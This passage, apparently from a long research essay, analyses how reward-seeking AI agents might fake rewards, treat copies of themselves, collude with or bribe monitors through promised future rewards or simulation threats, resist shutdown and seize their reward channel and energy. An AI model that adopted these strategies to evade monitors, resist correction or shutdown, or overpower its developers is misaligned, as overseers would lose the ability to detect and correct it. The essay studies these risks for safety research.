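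Everitt and colleagues discuss two answers to this. One is to let the reward function see the whole history of what the agent did and observed, so that it can withhold reward from an agent that went to fetch the tape. Such a function exists in principle, but anyone who could write it could probably write down the right behaviour instead. The other is Hibbard's proposal that an agent should score its model of the world rather than its observations. He gave the example of his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about the dogs themselves rather than the sight of them. Similarly, an agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens should still know that there is no diamond behind it.

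This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it can't, the agent may find beliefs that the function wrongly scores as success. Hibbard also admits that the designer has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and that the description may match nothing in that model. He supports the approach with examples but gives no general proof.

### What the remedies do for a reward-seeker

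These remedies work by changing what the agent wants. An agent that applies its current reward function to an accurate model of the grid wants diamonds, so it isn't a reward-seeker in any sense of the term. This helps developers who can write the agent's objective themselves, but nobody writes down what a language model wants. For language models, the more important question is how the same habits of thought would affect a model that already wants reward.

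On all three readings, judging the future by its present goal would stop a reward-seeking model from changing that goal, but not from faking its reward. An own-reward agent would still favour a future in which it has overwritten its reward, a register agent would favour writing to the register, and an any-reward agent would favour the tiny learners.

An accurate model of the world would help in fewer cases. It would stop a register agent from settling for a false display and an any-reward agent from settling for a false total, but neither is likely to want those. For an own-reward agent, the result depends on which event it counts as reward. If it wants the grader's approval, it already has no reason to forge a score. If it wants a 1 to arrive at its input, a forged 1 gives it exactly that, so an accurate model would not deter it.

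Developers can also protect the reward channel by isolating or encrypting it, though Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to keep working as agents become more capable. Protection would also be much easier against some kinds of reward-seeking agent than others. To stop a register agent, developers would have to protect one register. To stop an own-reward agent, they would have to close every route by which a number could reach it as reward, including rewiring. An any-reward agent could leave the protected channel alone and generate reward on a spare computer, if it could find one.

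### Would a capable agent refuse?

Some writers think that intelligent agents would mostly decline to fake their rewards. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their "utility measurement systems from corruption". Tomasik (2014) illustrates this with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which makes its users believe that all is well. Most people wouldn't plug in, because by their present values they would be abandoning their families and work. Similarly, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard says he isn't a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that addiction would make him stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about both now.

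Tomasik thinks the outcome depends on whether an agent scores an action before taking it or afterwards. If it scores the action afterwards, it can rewrite its utility function to approve of whatever it just did. If it scores the action beforehand, it can't cheat in this way. (He calls the argument speculative and says he isn't sure of the conclusion.)

The argument is right about agents with goals in the outside world, but it doesn't apply to agents that want reward, as Tomasik's formulas show. He writes an egoist's utility as its own happiness and a parent's utility as its own happiness plus half of each child's. Suppose everyone's happiness is 0.6, the machine would raise the user's to 1, and two neglected children would fall to 0.1 each. The parent gets 1.2 by staying out and 1.1 by plugging in, so the parent stays out. The egoist, judging the choice in advance by its original values,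 gets 0.6 by staying out and 1 by plugging in, so it plugs in.

An own-reward agent is in the egoist's position. It can protect its goal as carefully as Omohundro expects and still fake its reward, because faking satisfies that goal. Calling this self-deception is misleading, since the agent may understand exactly what it has done.

The reply does apply to agents with mixed motives, which trained models may well have. In the example, the parent refuses the machine only if they give each child's happiness more than 0.4 times the weight of their own. A model that wanted reward but also cared enough about finishing its user's work could refuse to forge a score for the same reason. How much it would need to care would depend on how much work the forgery left undone.

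### Agents that don't plan

The theory so far concerns agents that compare their options and choose the best one. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether agents that learn by trial and error behave as it predicts. He trained small neural networks on grid puzzles, including one where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents got a reward for solving the puzzle and also whenever their three "needs", such as a need to see new things, fell. He then gave some agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. In Everitt and colleagues' terms this is input tampering, because it changes the reward function's inputs but not the function itself.

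The set-up should have made faking harmless. Relieving a need gives only as much reward as the need had built up, so over an episode the agent can't get more from relief than its needs were worth at the start, 0.75. An agent that solved the puzzle could get at least 1.46 on every layout that Metoyer checked. The best of the solutions he compared used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal.

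Only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action produced an agent that reliably solved the door puzzle, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In the failed runs, the agents kept choosing almost at random rather than always pressing the reset. Metoyer concludes that the learning method failed, since the reward favoured solving the puzzle.

This is weak evidence about what agents want, because these networks had no concept of reward and may have had no wants. It does show that training can produce a different policy from the one calculated to be best. An agent learns nothing from a delusion box it never tries, as with the unpulled lever. But in Metoyer's puzzles the reset was one of only seven actions, so every agent was bound to try it early.

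Penalizing each use of the reset solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. Only 3 of 20 runs succeeded with a penalty of 0.01 per use, but all of them did with a penalty of 0.1.

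## What does the agent do about copies of itself?

An own-reward agent wants reward for itself, but after someone copies it, two later agents fit the word "itself" equally well. The philosopher Derek Parfit posed the same problem for people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his fission case, surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into the body of each of his two brothers. Both people who wake up remember his life, have his character and believe that they are Parfit. They can't both be right, since they are two different people, and neither has a better claim than the other. But it would be odd to say that Parfit has died, because he would have survived if just one transplant had worked.

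Parfit concluded that what matters is continuity of memory and character, not identity. If he divided into two people, he would have that continuity with both, so he thought dividing would be about as good as ordinary survival. This doesn't settle how an agent about to be copied should count its copies' rewards. If staying whole brings a reward of 0.6 and dividing brings each copy 0.45, the agent divides if it counts both copies' rewards in full and stays whole if it gives each half weight.

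Developers can split a language model's conversation at any point by continuing the same text twice. *The Artificial Self* argues that because people can copy, edit and simulate AI systems without the systems' knowledge, these systems face different strategic choices from humans with the same goals. Courts face a related problem, because when an AI agent causes harm, they must first work out which AI did it. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that even a "single" agent is often a collection of instances of several models.

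### Agents in slots

In *The Multi-Slot Framework* (in *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014), the computer scientist Laurent Orseau proves what idealised agents like AIXI would do about copying. He imagines numbered slots, each a computer or robot body that can hold one agent. At each step every agent acts, the environment copies or deletes agents, and each remaining agent receives an observation that includes a reward. The agents can't see their slot numbers or affect one another.

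AIXI adds up the rewards in its future percepts. With several slots, its definition must specify which percepts those are, and Orseau's paper lists many consistent ways to choose. An agent could count the percepts of its first copy only, of every agent with the same memories, or of every agent that shares an ancestor with it. It could even count the percept at each step t in the slot numbered with the t-th prime.

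Orseau concentrates on two kinds of agent. A copy-centred agent counts the rewards of all its direct copies, with equal weights that add up to 1. It can't count every copy in full, because copies may multiply faster than the discount shrinks their rewards. If the agent doubled at every step and γ were 0.9, the total weight after n steps would be 1.8ⁿ, which grows without limit, so the agent couldn't compare its options. He calls the equal weighting an arbitrary choice.

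Orseau's slides interpret the weighting in two ways. The agent may care equally about all its copies, or it may expect to become one of them without knowing which. Both interpretations give the same numbers, but only the second explains why the weights must add up to 1, as probabilities do. Under the first, an agent with two copies could care fully about both, at least where the sums stay finite.

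A slot-centred agent counts only the rewards in one slot. Orseau compares the slot to a bank account whose balance the agent wants to raise, ignoring all other accounts. In one version, the agent and all its copies care about the same fixed slot. In another, the agent cares about whichever slot it thinks it occupies now, so copies in different slots have different aims if they can tell which slots they are in.

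### Two ways to teleport

At each step in the simpler of Orseau's two test cases, the agent can stay in its slot for a reward of R′ or have the environment move it to the next slot for a reward of R. A copy-centred agent has exactly one continuation either way, so it moves whenever R exceeds R′. A slot-centred agent never moves if R′ is above 0, because it places no value on reward earned in other slots.

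In the other case, going creates a copy in the next slot, which receives R. The original stays where it is and receives 0, and one step later the environment deletes it. Let V be the value of always copying to a copy-centred agent. Half the weight goes to the new copy, which receives R and can go on copying. The other half goes to the doomed original, which receives nothing now or later:

V = ½(R + γV) + ½ × 0

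Solving this gives V = R/(2 − γ). Never copying is worth R′ + γR′ + γ²R′ + …, which is R′/(1 − γ). The agent therefore copies only if

R > R′(2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, R has to be more than 11 times R′, and at γ = 0.99 more than 101 times. The threshold is so high because each time the agent copies itself, it loses half of everything it would have received afterwards. After copying itself ten times, the agent has given its surviving copy about a thousandth of the original weight.

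Once AIXI has enough experience of the set-up, it copies itself whenever R exceeds R′. Its record contains only the rewards of copies that survived, so it has never seen copying go badly. The original gets a reward of 0 and could learn from that, but the environment deletes the original before its actions can have any effect.

Orseau illustrates this with a story about people. Someone goes to sleep in a grey room and a machine duplicates them. The left copy wakes in a blue room with $100,000, and the right copy dies painlessly in a red room. Before deciding whether to accept the offer, the person has to go through the procedure 1,000 times without payment, and wakes in the blue room every time. If they predict the future from that record, they will accept happily. But any surviving copy would have the same record, whatever happened to the others.

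Then the organisers announce that the left copy will go to the red room the next night. The record fits "I am always the left copy" and "I always wake in the blue room" equally well, but the two hypotheses now make opposite predictions. A copy-centred person wouldn't consult the record, because they already give half weight to whoever wakes in the red room.

The slot-centred agent behaves more strangely when it has to learn how the copying works. Orseau gave it a range of possible worlds that differ in which slots the copies end up in, and set R equal to R′. The agent counts only worlds in which it has always been in slot 1. If someone forces it to copy for long enough, it puts nearly all its weight on worlds in which copying keeps it in slot 1, so it keeps copying. If someone forces it to stay, it keeps staying. Orseau describes this as an identity that the agent acquires by habit.

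### The other readings

An any-reward agent is simpler to predict. If it copies at every step for T steps, the surviving copies collect R each time and the doomed originals add 0, for a total of TR. If it never copies, the total is TR′. It copies whenever R exceeds R′. (If it cared about average reward, it would need R to be more than twice R′, because half the recipients would get nothing.)

| | When it agrees to move | When it agrees to copying, at γ = 0.9 |
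| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy-centred agent | R > R′ | R > 11R′ |
| Slot-centred agent | never | never |
| AIXI | R > R′ | R > R′ |
| Any-reward agent | R > R′ | R > R′ |

AIXI and the any-reward agent make the same choice for different reasons, and they would choose differently if the doomed original received a reward of −1 instead of 0. With R at 1 and R′ at 0.5, the any-reward agent would get a total of 0 from each copying, so it would refuse. AIXI would still accept, because no survivor remembers the −1.

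The agents in the first three rows all want their own reward, but they range from copying themselves for any gain to never copying themselves. So to predict what an agent will do about copying, one has to know what it counts as its own future, as well as that it has a de se want for reward.

The slot-centred agent with a fixed slot resembles a register agent, which would also refuse to leave if its register stopped filling up when it left. But Orseau's agent counts reward only if it has stayed in the slot and collected it itself. A register agent doesn't care who produces the number, so it would leave willingly if a better program took its place, or if it could first set the register to its highest value and be sure the number would last. The version that cares about whichever slot it occupies now is further from the register reading, since "the slot I am in" is a de se description.

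Something like both of Orseau's cases already happens to language models. A server can move a conversation by pausing it and continuing it on another machine. A model that sends out sub-agents is copying itself, and one that continues from its own summary is moving with partial memory loss. Meinke expects such training to push models towards treating other instances' success as their own, which would make a slot-centred model unlikely.

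### When are two instances the same?

Orseau's agents can't affect each other, but instances of a language model often can. They may grade each other's work, share code or watch each other for misbehaviour. Whether they are "the same AI" then has several answers, because two instances can have any of these things in common:

- weights, or only a pretraining run, if developers trained them differently afterwards
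- context, meaning the text they are working from, and with it the activations, the internal numbers that a model computes from that text
- a memory bank, where one instance leaves notes that another can read
- a reward
- a role in training, such as debater or judge

Agents can share some of their weights, context and reward without sharing all three. If one model plays red, blue and green in a game, and developers train it on each colour's moves using that colour's score, the three players share weights and context but not reward. If two companies' models take turns writing one answer and developers train both on a single score, the models share a context and a reward but not weights.

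Redwood Research defines an action's "terminal allies" as the actions that unconditionally work towards the same thing. An on-episode reward-seeker's terminal allies are the actions that share its reward. The two companies' models are therefore allies, while the red and green players are not, even though they share the same weights. A model that wants reward for all its own instances is allied with every instance that has its weights. Any-reward agents are all allies, whoever built them, and register agents are allies if they care about the same register.

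Shared weights and context still affect how easily instances can cooperate. If a model writes some code and then reviews it in the same conversation, the reviewer can read activations that the coder computed, including any signal that it is time to cheat. Starting the review in a fresh conversation prevents this but doesn't change the reviewer's goals.

### Grading another instance

Suppose instance A has cheated on a task, and instance B grades it in a separate episode. An accurate grade gives A a reward of 0.2, and a falsely high one gives it 1. B receives 1 for its grading unless developers discover the grade was false, in which case B gets 0 and they reduce A's reward to 0.2. Let p be the chance that they discover a false grade.

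| | B expects | A expects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate grade | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Generous grade | 1 − p | 1 − 0.8p | 2 − 1.8p |

If B is an own-reward agent that cares about its current episode, it grades accurately as long as p is above 0. Without the check (p = 0), it has no reason to prefer either grade. An any-reward agent grades generously unless p is above about 44%. A register agent attached to B's register grades accurately, while one attached to A's register grades generously unless discovery is certain.

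If B wants reward for all instances with its weights, it treats A as an any-reward agent would when A is a copy, but grades A accurately when A is a rival company's model. Giving the same grader work from a copy and work from a rival could therefore distinguish the three motives.

An own-reward agent may also grade too harshly. If training judges each attempt against its group's average, as group relative policy optimisation does, an agent that cares about its update number gains by marking down the other attempts in its group. Agents with this competitive motive would be poor graders, but Redwood Research suggests they might be less likely to collude.

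The same reasoning applies when B is a monitor, an instance whose job is to report misbehaviour by a deployed model. Redwood Research thinks an on-episode reward-seeker would probably report a copy of itself, because it gains nothing by hiding the copy's misbehaviour and there is some chance that developers will use the case for training. If developers used reward-seekers as monitors, a model trying to seize control would have to avoid being caught by its own copies.

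This protection fails once attacks become too subtle for developers to recognise even after careful inspection. Developers might mark a true report as a false alarm, and an own-reward monitor that expected this would keep quiet. Redwood Research also worries about monitors with mixed motives. A monitor that cared slightly about some long-term goal could pursue that goal by hiding an attack it was confident nobody would recognise, because it would lose almost no reward by doing so.

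Everything so far assumes that A and B have separate rewards. If they share a score that B's grade helps determine, an own-reward B will give A full marks. Developers who want an honest grader should therefore give it a separate episode and reward it for accuracy.

### Giving up reward to help

Helping raises a similar question, except that B now gives up some of its own reward, c, so that A gains reward b.

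| B's want | Does B help A? |
| --- | --- |
| Own reward, this episode | Only if they share a reward and helping raises it |
| Reward for all its own instances | If A is a copy and b > c |
| Any reward | If b > c |
| A high number in B's register | No |
| A high number in A's register | Whenever b > 0 |

The table leaves out one reason own-reward agents might help. Two copies with the same weights, A and B, may face the same choice of whether to give up 0.1 reward to raise the other's by 0.3. If B assumes that A's decision doesn't depend on its own, helping only lowers its reward by 0.1. But B may think that A will help with 90% probability if B helps and with 10% probability if it doesn't. B then expects 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 more reward from A if it helps than if it doesn't, which leaves it 0.14 ahead after the 0.1 it gives up. This is how the self-predicting agent of Meulemans and colleagues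 came to cooperate with its copy.

In these cases an own-reward agent behaves like an any-reward agent, so cooperation between copies is not good evidence about whose reward they want. One-sided cases give clearer evidence. For example, if B grades work that A has already handed in, and A will never grade B, then B gets no reward from being similar to A.

### Promised rewards

A copy could try to get past its monitor by promising that, once it controls the training system, it will retrieve the record of this episode and assign it a very high reward. An on-episode reward-seeker could value this promise because the reward would attach to its current actions, even if it arrived years later. If the monitor expects a reward of 0.8 for reporting and the copy offers 10 for silence, silence has the higher expected reward once the monitor thinks the promise has more than an 8% chance of being kept.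 If the copy offered only 1, the usual maximum, that chance would have to be above 80%. Redwood Research points out that the copy may not even need to make the offer, since the monitor might expect the reward anyway.

Whether the copy would reward those who helped it is a case of what decision theorists call Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if she believes he will pay her in town. Once there, he has no selfish reason to pay, and if she can tell that, she leaves him in the desert. A copy that has already won is in the same position as the man in town. Redwood Research says that reinforcement learning should in theory favour agents that don't reciprocate in such cases. But a system in full control of the rewards would give up almost nothing by rewarding its helpers, so even slight regard for them would be enough to make it do so.

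Another reason for doubt is that monitors may not care about anything so far in the future. Developers can also delete monitors' transcripts so that nobody can train on them later. Redwood Research thinks developers would lose little by this, since they could run a new monitor on the same material if they needed to correct a mistake. But developers may want to revise rewards themselves when they find out months later that some work was faulty, and a model trained this way would learn that rewards can come late.

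### Which copy am I?

Deleting the transcript wouldn't stop a successful copy from simulating the episode. Redwood Research cites a speculative possibility that Carlsmith raised. An AI with no long-term goals might come to believe that it is in a simulation, which a later AI that has taken control is running to reward it for helping with the takeover.

Suppose monitor B gets a reward of 1 for reporting an attack and 0 for letting it through. If the attack succeeds, the attacker runs nine simulations of the same episode, giving 1 to each simulated monitor that lets the attack through and 0 to any that reports it. Each simulated monitor sees exactly what the original saw.

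An any-reward agent lets the attack through, even if it is certain that it is the original, because the total reward is 9 if it does and 1 if it reports. The winner doesn't need simulations to get this result, since rewarding nine other recipients would work as well. A register agent that cares about the real B's register reports, because that register gets 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. It can ignore the chance that it is in a simulation, because nothing it did there would change the real register.

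An own-reward agent can know all of this and still not know what to do. If it is the original, it gets a reward of 1 for reporting and 0 for staying silent. If it is one of the simulations, the rewards are reversed. If the probability that it is simulated is s, its expected reward is s for silence and 1 − s for reporting, so it stays silent when s is above 50%. All three kinds of agent may need to find out where they are to know what their actions will do, as the agent at the two terminals did. Only the own-reward agent also needs to know which copy it is to judge whether an outcome is good for it, because only U_own contains i and t. Someone who can make it doubt which copy it is can therefore change its behaviour without giving the original any reward.

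The argument is partly circular. If the attack can succeed only by getting past this monitor, and the monitor is the kind that reports, there will never be any simulations, so the monitor can be sure that it is the original and that reporting is best. A monitor of the kind that gives in should expect to be a simulation with 90% probability, so giving in is best for it. Both attitudes are self-confirming, and reporting has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.9.

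The reasoning is no longer circular if the attacker might win some other way and run the nine simulations anyway. Let h be the chance of that. One method weights every possible instance by the chance that it exists, which gives 9h simulated monitors for each original, so silence is the better choice once h is above about 11%. Another starts with h as the chance that the simulations happen and divides it equally among the ten monitors that would exist, so s is 0.9h and silence is better only if h is above about 56%. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, and training gives a model little reason to adopt either, much as nothing forced Orseau's copy-centred agent to weight its copies equally.

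Developers can also run simulations. They already test monitors with staged attacks and reward reporting. If they ran 100 tests that the monitor couldn't distinguish from this episode, then even if the nine hostile simulations were certain to happen, they would make up only 9 of 110 cases, or about 8%. A conditioning agent, which behaves as though it were in training whatever the evidence, would reach a similar answer by asking what kind of training would produce this episode, because its past training would point to developers who reward reporting.

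The argument also assumes that the agent wants a number in a simulation. If the agent cares about its usual grader's approval, a stranger's simulation can't provide it. If it cares about the number that training uses to change it, the simulator would have to train the copies, not just show them a 1.

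## Will the agent protect its reward channel, and will it protect itself?

An agent that has forged a perfect reward can't gain anything more, but it could lose that reward if someone undid the forgery or switched the agent off. Ring and Orseau showed that a reward-maximising agent would use the delusion box, then asked how it would behave if it could also die.

### An agent that only needs to survive

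In this second set-up, Ring and Orseau put the agent's program inside its environment, which can read and rewrite it. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action, a program for the delusion box (which can change the agent's inputs before they reach it) and the code it wants to run next. The environment determines which code actually runs.

They compare the reward-maximising agent with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step where its code is still the original code and 0 otherwise. They show that the best policy is the same for both, given these conditions:

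- The environment can run only two programs, the original agent or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0.
- The agent can still see what the box received, including its true reward, so forging doesn't blind it.
- The agent already knows how its world works and has nothing to learn.

While the original code runs, it sets the reward to 1, because an optimal agent wouldn't choose less. When the simpleton runs, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is running, which is how the survival agent's utility is defined. Since both agents also look equally far ahead, they rank all plans identically.

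Ring and Orseau think the result holds more widely. They expect real reward-maximising agents with a delusion box to behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", and they expect agents that have to learn about their world to end up doing the same. They argue for both extensions but don't prove them.

The condition about the simpleton limits the result most. Suppose the environment could also replace the agent with a tiny program that always set the box to 1. The survival agent would refuse because its code would be gone. The reward-maximising agent protects its code only to keep the rewards coming. It would not object to the replacement, because the rewards would keep arriving in the same input stream, and it would prefer the tiny program if that program were harder to attack.

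The result also depends on the agent being able to forge its reward. Without a delusion box, the reward-maximising agent might accept a small risk of deletion to get a reward of 0.9 a step instead of 0.6, but the survival agent never would.

Other agents with a box would also try to survive, though less single-mindedly. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. A prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because using the box blinds it, but it needs information to stay alive. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, but survival isn't enough for it, because it can stay alive without learning anything.

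None of this shows that training produces such agents. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) notes the same gap in earlier proofs that most reward functions encourage agents to seek power, since a trained agent may not have learned to optimise its reward. It then argues, under assumptions about how training shapes goals, that trained agents are still likely to have incentives to seek power.

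### Security is never complete

In Cohen and colleagues' thought experiment, the agent concludes that reward is whatever its camera records, so it wants to keep a paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. Cohen argues in his Hear This Idea interview that forging the number alone would be a poor plan because people would notice and switch the agent off, so it would also have to stop them from interfering.

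In the University of Oxford's account, the agent also guards against threats other than people, spending an extraordinary amount of energy on the remote chance that a comet hits its sensors. Cohen's example is an agent that can raise its chance of perfect reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. The agent's goal doesn't penalize energy use, so it would pursue even this small gain, though people would find it wasteful. The chance never reaches 1, so the agent always has a use for more energy, and people need some of that energy to grow food. Cohen assumes that some route to taking over the world probably exists, and that a much more capable player will probably win a contest that can be won.

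The extra protection is worth only 0.0000009 of the million years' reward, so if getting the energy meant a conflict with people, the agent would do better to leave them alone unless its chance of losing were below about one in a million. The risk that people will switch it off is a much stronger reason to fight than comets are. If the agent thought its developers had a 10% chance of switching it off, it would do better to start a conflict that it was 95% sure of winning. The claim that it would take everything holds only if it has become so strong that taking more carries almost no risk.

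Cohen doubts that a second advanced agent would protect people. He expects two such agents of about equal ability to cooperate, because a single defence against comets would protect both of their reward channels.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent wouldn't behave this way. To see how much the horizon matters, suppose that an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step while it controls its channel. Just before each payment, there is a chance p that it loses the channel for good. Over H steps it expects

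V = (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ᴴ

Now suppose that some protective measure would cut p from 1% to 0.1%.

| Steps ahead | Expected reward without protection | Expected reward with protection | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 62.8 | 95.1 | 32.3 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 632 | 533 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 999 | 900 |

If building the protection meant giving up 5 units of reward, an agent that looked 10 steps ahead wouldn't build it, but one that looked 100 steps ahead would. A language model that wants reward only for its current episode often has just one reward to protect. If it has a 1% chance of losing that reward, perfect protection is worth 1% of the reward. The argument about energy therefore depends on the agent having a long horizon as well as wanting reward.

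A short horizon can turn out to be longer than developers intended. Cohen describes an agent that maximises its reward over the next hour, with a timer to signal the hour's end. If the agent could break the timer in an hour and a half, the period over which it maximises reward might never end. He says developers should therefore ask how long the agent would need to break the timer, which could be much less time than it would need to seize the world.

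Episodes can also be long. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) points out that an agent whose single task is to advance the frontier of AI capabilities has more reason to undermine its developers than many agents that each do a small part of the work. However, agents collaborate less well when the work is divided this way. Revising rewards months later has a similar effect to a long episode, because it gives the agent a reason to care about the reward channel until its reward is final.

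### Is death worth zero?

So far, we have assumed that an agent that loses its channel or dies gets zero reward, and that this is the worst outcome. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that an idealised agent's attitude to death depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative.

Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, because an agent that receives no more percepts can take no more actions. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this missing probability exactly like the chance of entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

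Suppose an agent earns 0.6 a step and its discount is 0.9, so staying alive is worth 6 and dying is worth 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −4 but dying is still worth 0. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, because it lowers the value of every option equally. Here it lowers the value of every option except death. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards can't be negative (provided some other action is worth more than 0), and will seek it if they are all negative.

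They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could become superintelligent. They admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question this interpretation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a chance of death, and they propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. They study a rule that assumes the worst possible rewards. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst future gives −1 at every step and is worth −10, so the agent in the example would rather stay alive, which is worth −4.

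The same rule can also make an agent bolder. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment where a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky action gives 2, but the risky action has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by ½, the next by ¼, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the risky action is worth only ⅔ if the steps missing after the interaction ends count as 0. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so if the agent assumes a reward of 1 for each missing step, the risky action is worth 4/3. Two agents with the same probabilities and rewards would therefore choose differently if one counted the missing steps as 0 and the other as 1.

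Training doesn't show a language model what its reward would be after it was shut down, so its attitude to shutdown depends on how it generalises. An agent that cares about the number used in its update may even prefer to be stopped. In group relative policy optimisation, for example, an attempt that scores 0.4 when the group averages 0.6 gets an update number of −0.2. If developers discarded interrupted attempts, stopping this one would raise its number to 0. An agent that cares about its logged score would rather finish the attempt and get 0.4.

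Surviving danger also makes AIXI believe its world is safer. Suppose it starts out thinking that a world with a 10% chance of death at each step is as likely as a perfectly safe one. After it survives 20 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of only about 11%, even if that is the world it lives in. As in Orseau's copying case, its record contains only survivals. Such an agent would protect itself less after each narrow escape. Martin and colleagues add that it can remain wary of risks it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, because it has learned nothing about whether they would kill it.

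### What each reading protects

Suppose instance A would earn 0.6 a step for ten more steps, and its score goes into register 7. The developers could let A run, replace it with a successor that earns 0.9 a step through the same register, or shut A down and fix register 7 at 1.

| | A receives | Total over all recipients | Sum of the numbers in register 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps running | 6 | 6 | 6 |
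| A successor takes over | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| A shuts down and register 7 stays at 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An own-reward agent wants to keep running because it needs both a working reward channel and to be there to receive the reward. If the successor were a copy of A, whether A would protect itself from being replaced would depend on whether it counted the copy as its own future.

A language model, though, is typically rewarded after the instance has stopped writing, so the instance needs the record of its episode to last until the grader has scored it and the training program has used the score, but it doesn't need to stay switched on itself. An on-episode reward-seeker would therefore object to a shutdown that lowered its score, or to developers deleting its transcript before grading it. It would have no reason to mind if they retired the whole model the next day, but a model that wants reward for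 every instance with its weights would object, because it would lose all the later rewards.

Redwood Research expects that some reward-seekers would admit to being misaligned if developers rewarded the admission. But if developers retire every model that admits it, the remaining models will be those that want to stay deployed or don't believe they would be rewarded.

Developers might also try to train an agent not to care how long it runs. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a reward of 9 to a reward of 8 in a ten-step life, but it wouldn't give up anything to extend that life to 10,000 steps. An own-reward agent with these preferences wouldn't resist shutdown, but it would still guard its reward channel while it ran, because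 it would prefer ten steps with reward to ten steps without.

A register agent attached to register 7 chooses the last row of the table and accepts shutdown. It might even delete itself. Suppose nervous engineers would wipe the machine holding the register with 50% probability if the agent kept running, but with only 5% probability if it were gone. Deleting itself would then serve its goal best. But if the agent were the register's only defence against being wiped, it would protect itself as carefully as an own-reward agent would, for as long as it wanted the number to last.

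*Reward button alignment* considers an agent that wants its developer to press one particular button. If the agent became powerful enough, it would seize the button and probably try to get rid of people who might interfere. The essay distinguishes wanting the button pressed from wanting reward, just as wanting to eat when hungry differs from wanting the reward that eating brings. It also says that the agent might build more buttons, each connected back to the agent. An agent that cared only about the original button would have no use for a second one, so building one would suggest that it wants "a button that rewards me", which is a de se want. The essay leaves open what the agent would do, because it's hard to predict how a learned value will apply in new situations.

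An any-reward agent chooses the successor. It would protect its own channel only if that were the best use of its effort. If it could protect either its own reward of 0.6 a step or a server where 100 other instances each get 0.5 a step, it would protect the server. It would also let developers shut it down if they used its chips to produce more reward for others.

That doesn't make the any-reward agent easy to control, because it would resist any plan to end training in general, including the training of rival models. It also has a stronger reason than an own-reward agent to compete with people for resources. Once an own-reward agent has forged a perfect reward, more energy only makes that reward slightly more certain. An any-reward agent that adds up reward can double its total by doubling the number of computers that run learning programs. Its utility function has no marked time, so it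 has no short horizon. Cohen's conclusion about energy therefore applies more directly to this agent than to the own-reward agent he had in mind, even without forgery.

### What a guaranteed payment would change

Developers could try to remove the agent's motive for seizing the reward channel by giving the agent high reward anyway. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that they should do this when an AI's unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy. The agent would then gain less by disempowering its developers, and it would lose the reward if they noticed it doing something dangerous.

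Suppose an own-reward agent expects a reward of 0.6 from doing its task. Trying to seize control of the grader would give it 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so it would try only if its chance of success were above 60%. If developers promised it a reward of 1 for not trying, and it was 95% sure they would keep the promise, it would try only if its chance of success were above 95%.

So the payment works only as long as the agent trusts its developers more than its own ability to win. Redwood Research doubts that this will last, although it is somewhat sceptical that wanting reward for one episode would lead an agent to take over the world. Even if it wanted little, a capable enough agent might find it more reliable to enforce the outcome itself than to depend on unpredictable people. An agent with a long horizon would also have to trust its developers to keep paying after they had built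 much more powerful systems.

Whether an AI gambles for more reward also depends on how much it could win. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes an AI called Alex that wouldn't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of leaving it with 0. This implies that nothing Alex could win is worth more than about 1.01 to it. If it thought it could give itself a reward of 10, and valued that ten times as much as a reward of 1, it would gamble at any chance of success above 10%. Developers also have to give the reward in the right form. Alex wants them to compute a gradient, so writing a 1 in a log file wouldn't count.

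A register agent is easy to satisfy, because developers only have to fill its register and keep the machine safe. An any-reward agent that cares about total reward can never be fully satisfied. One that cares about average reward can be satisfied by giving every recipient the maximum, but developers could then no longer use rewards to train the models.

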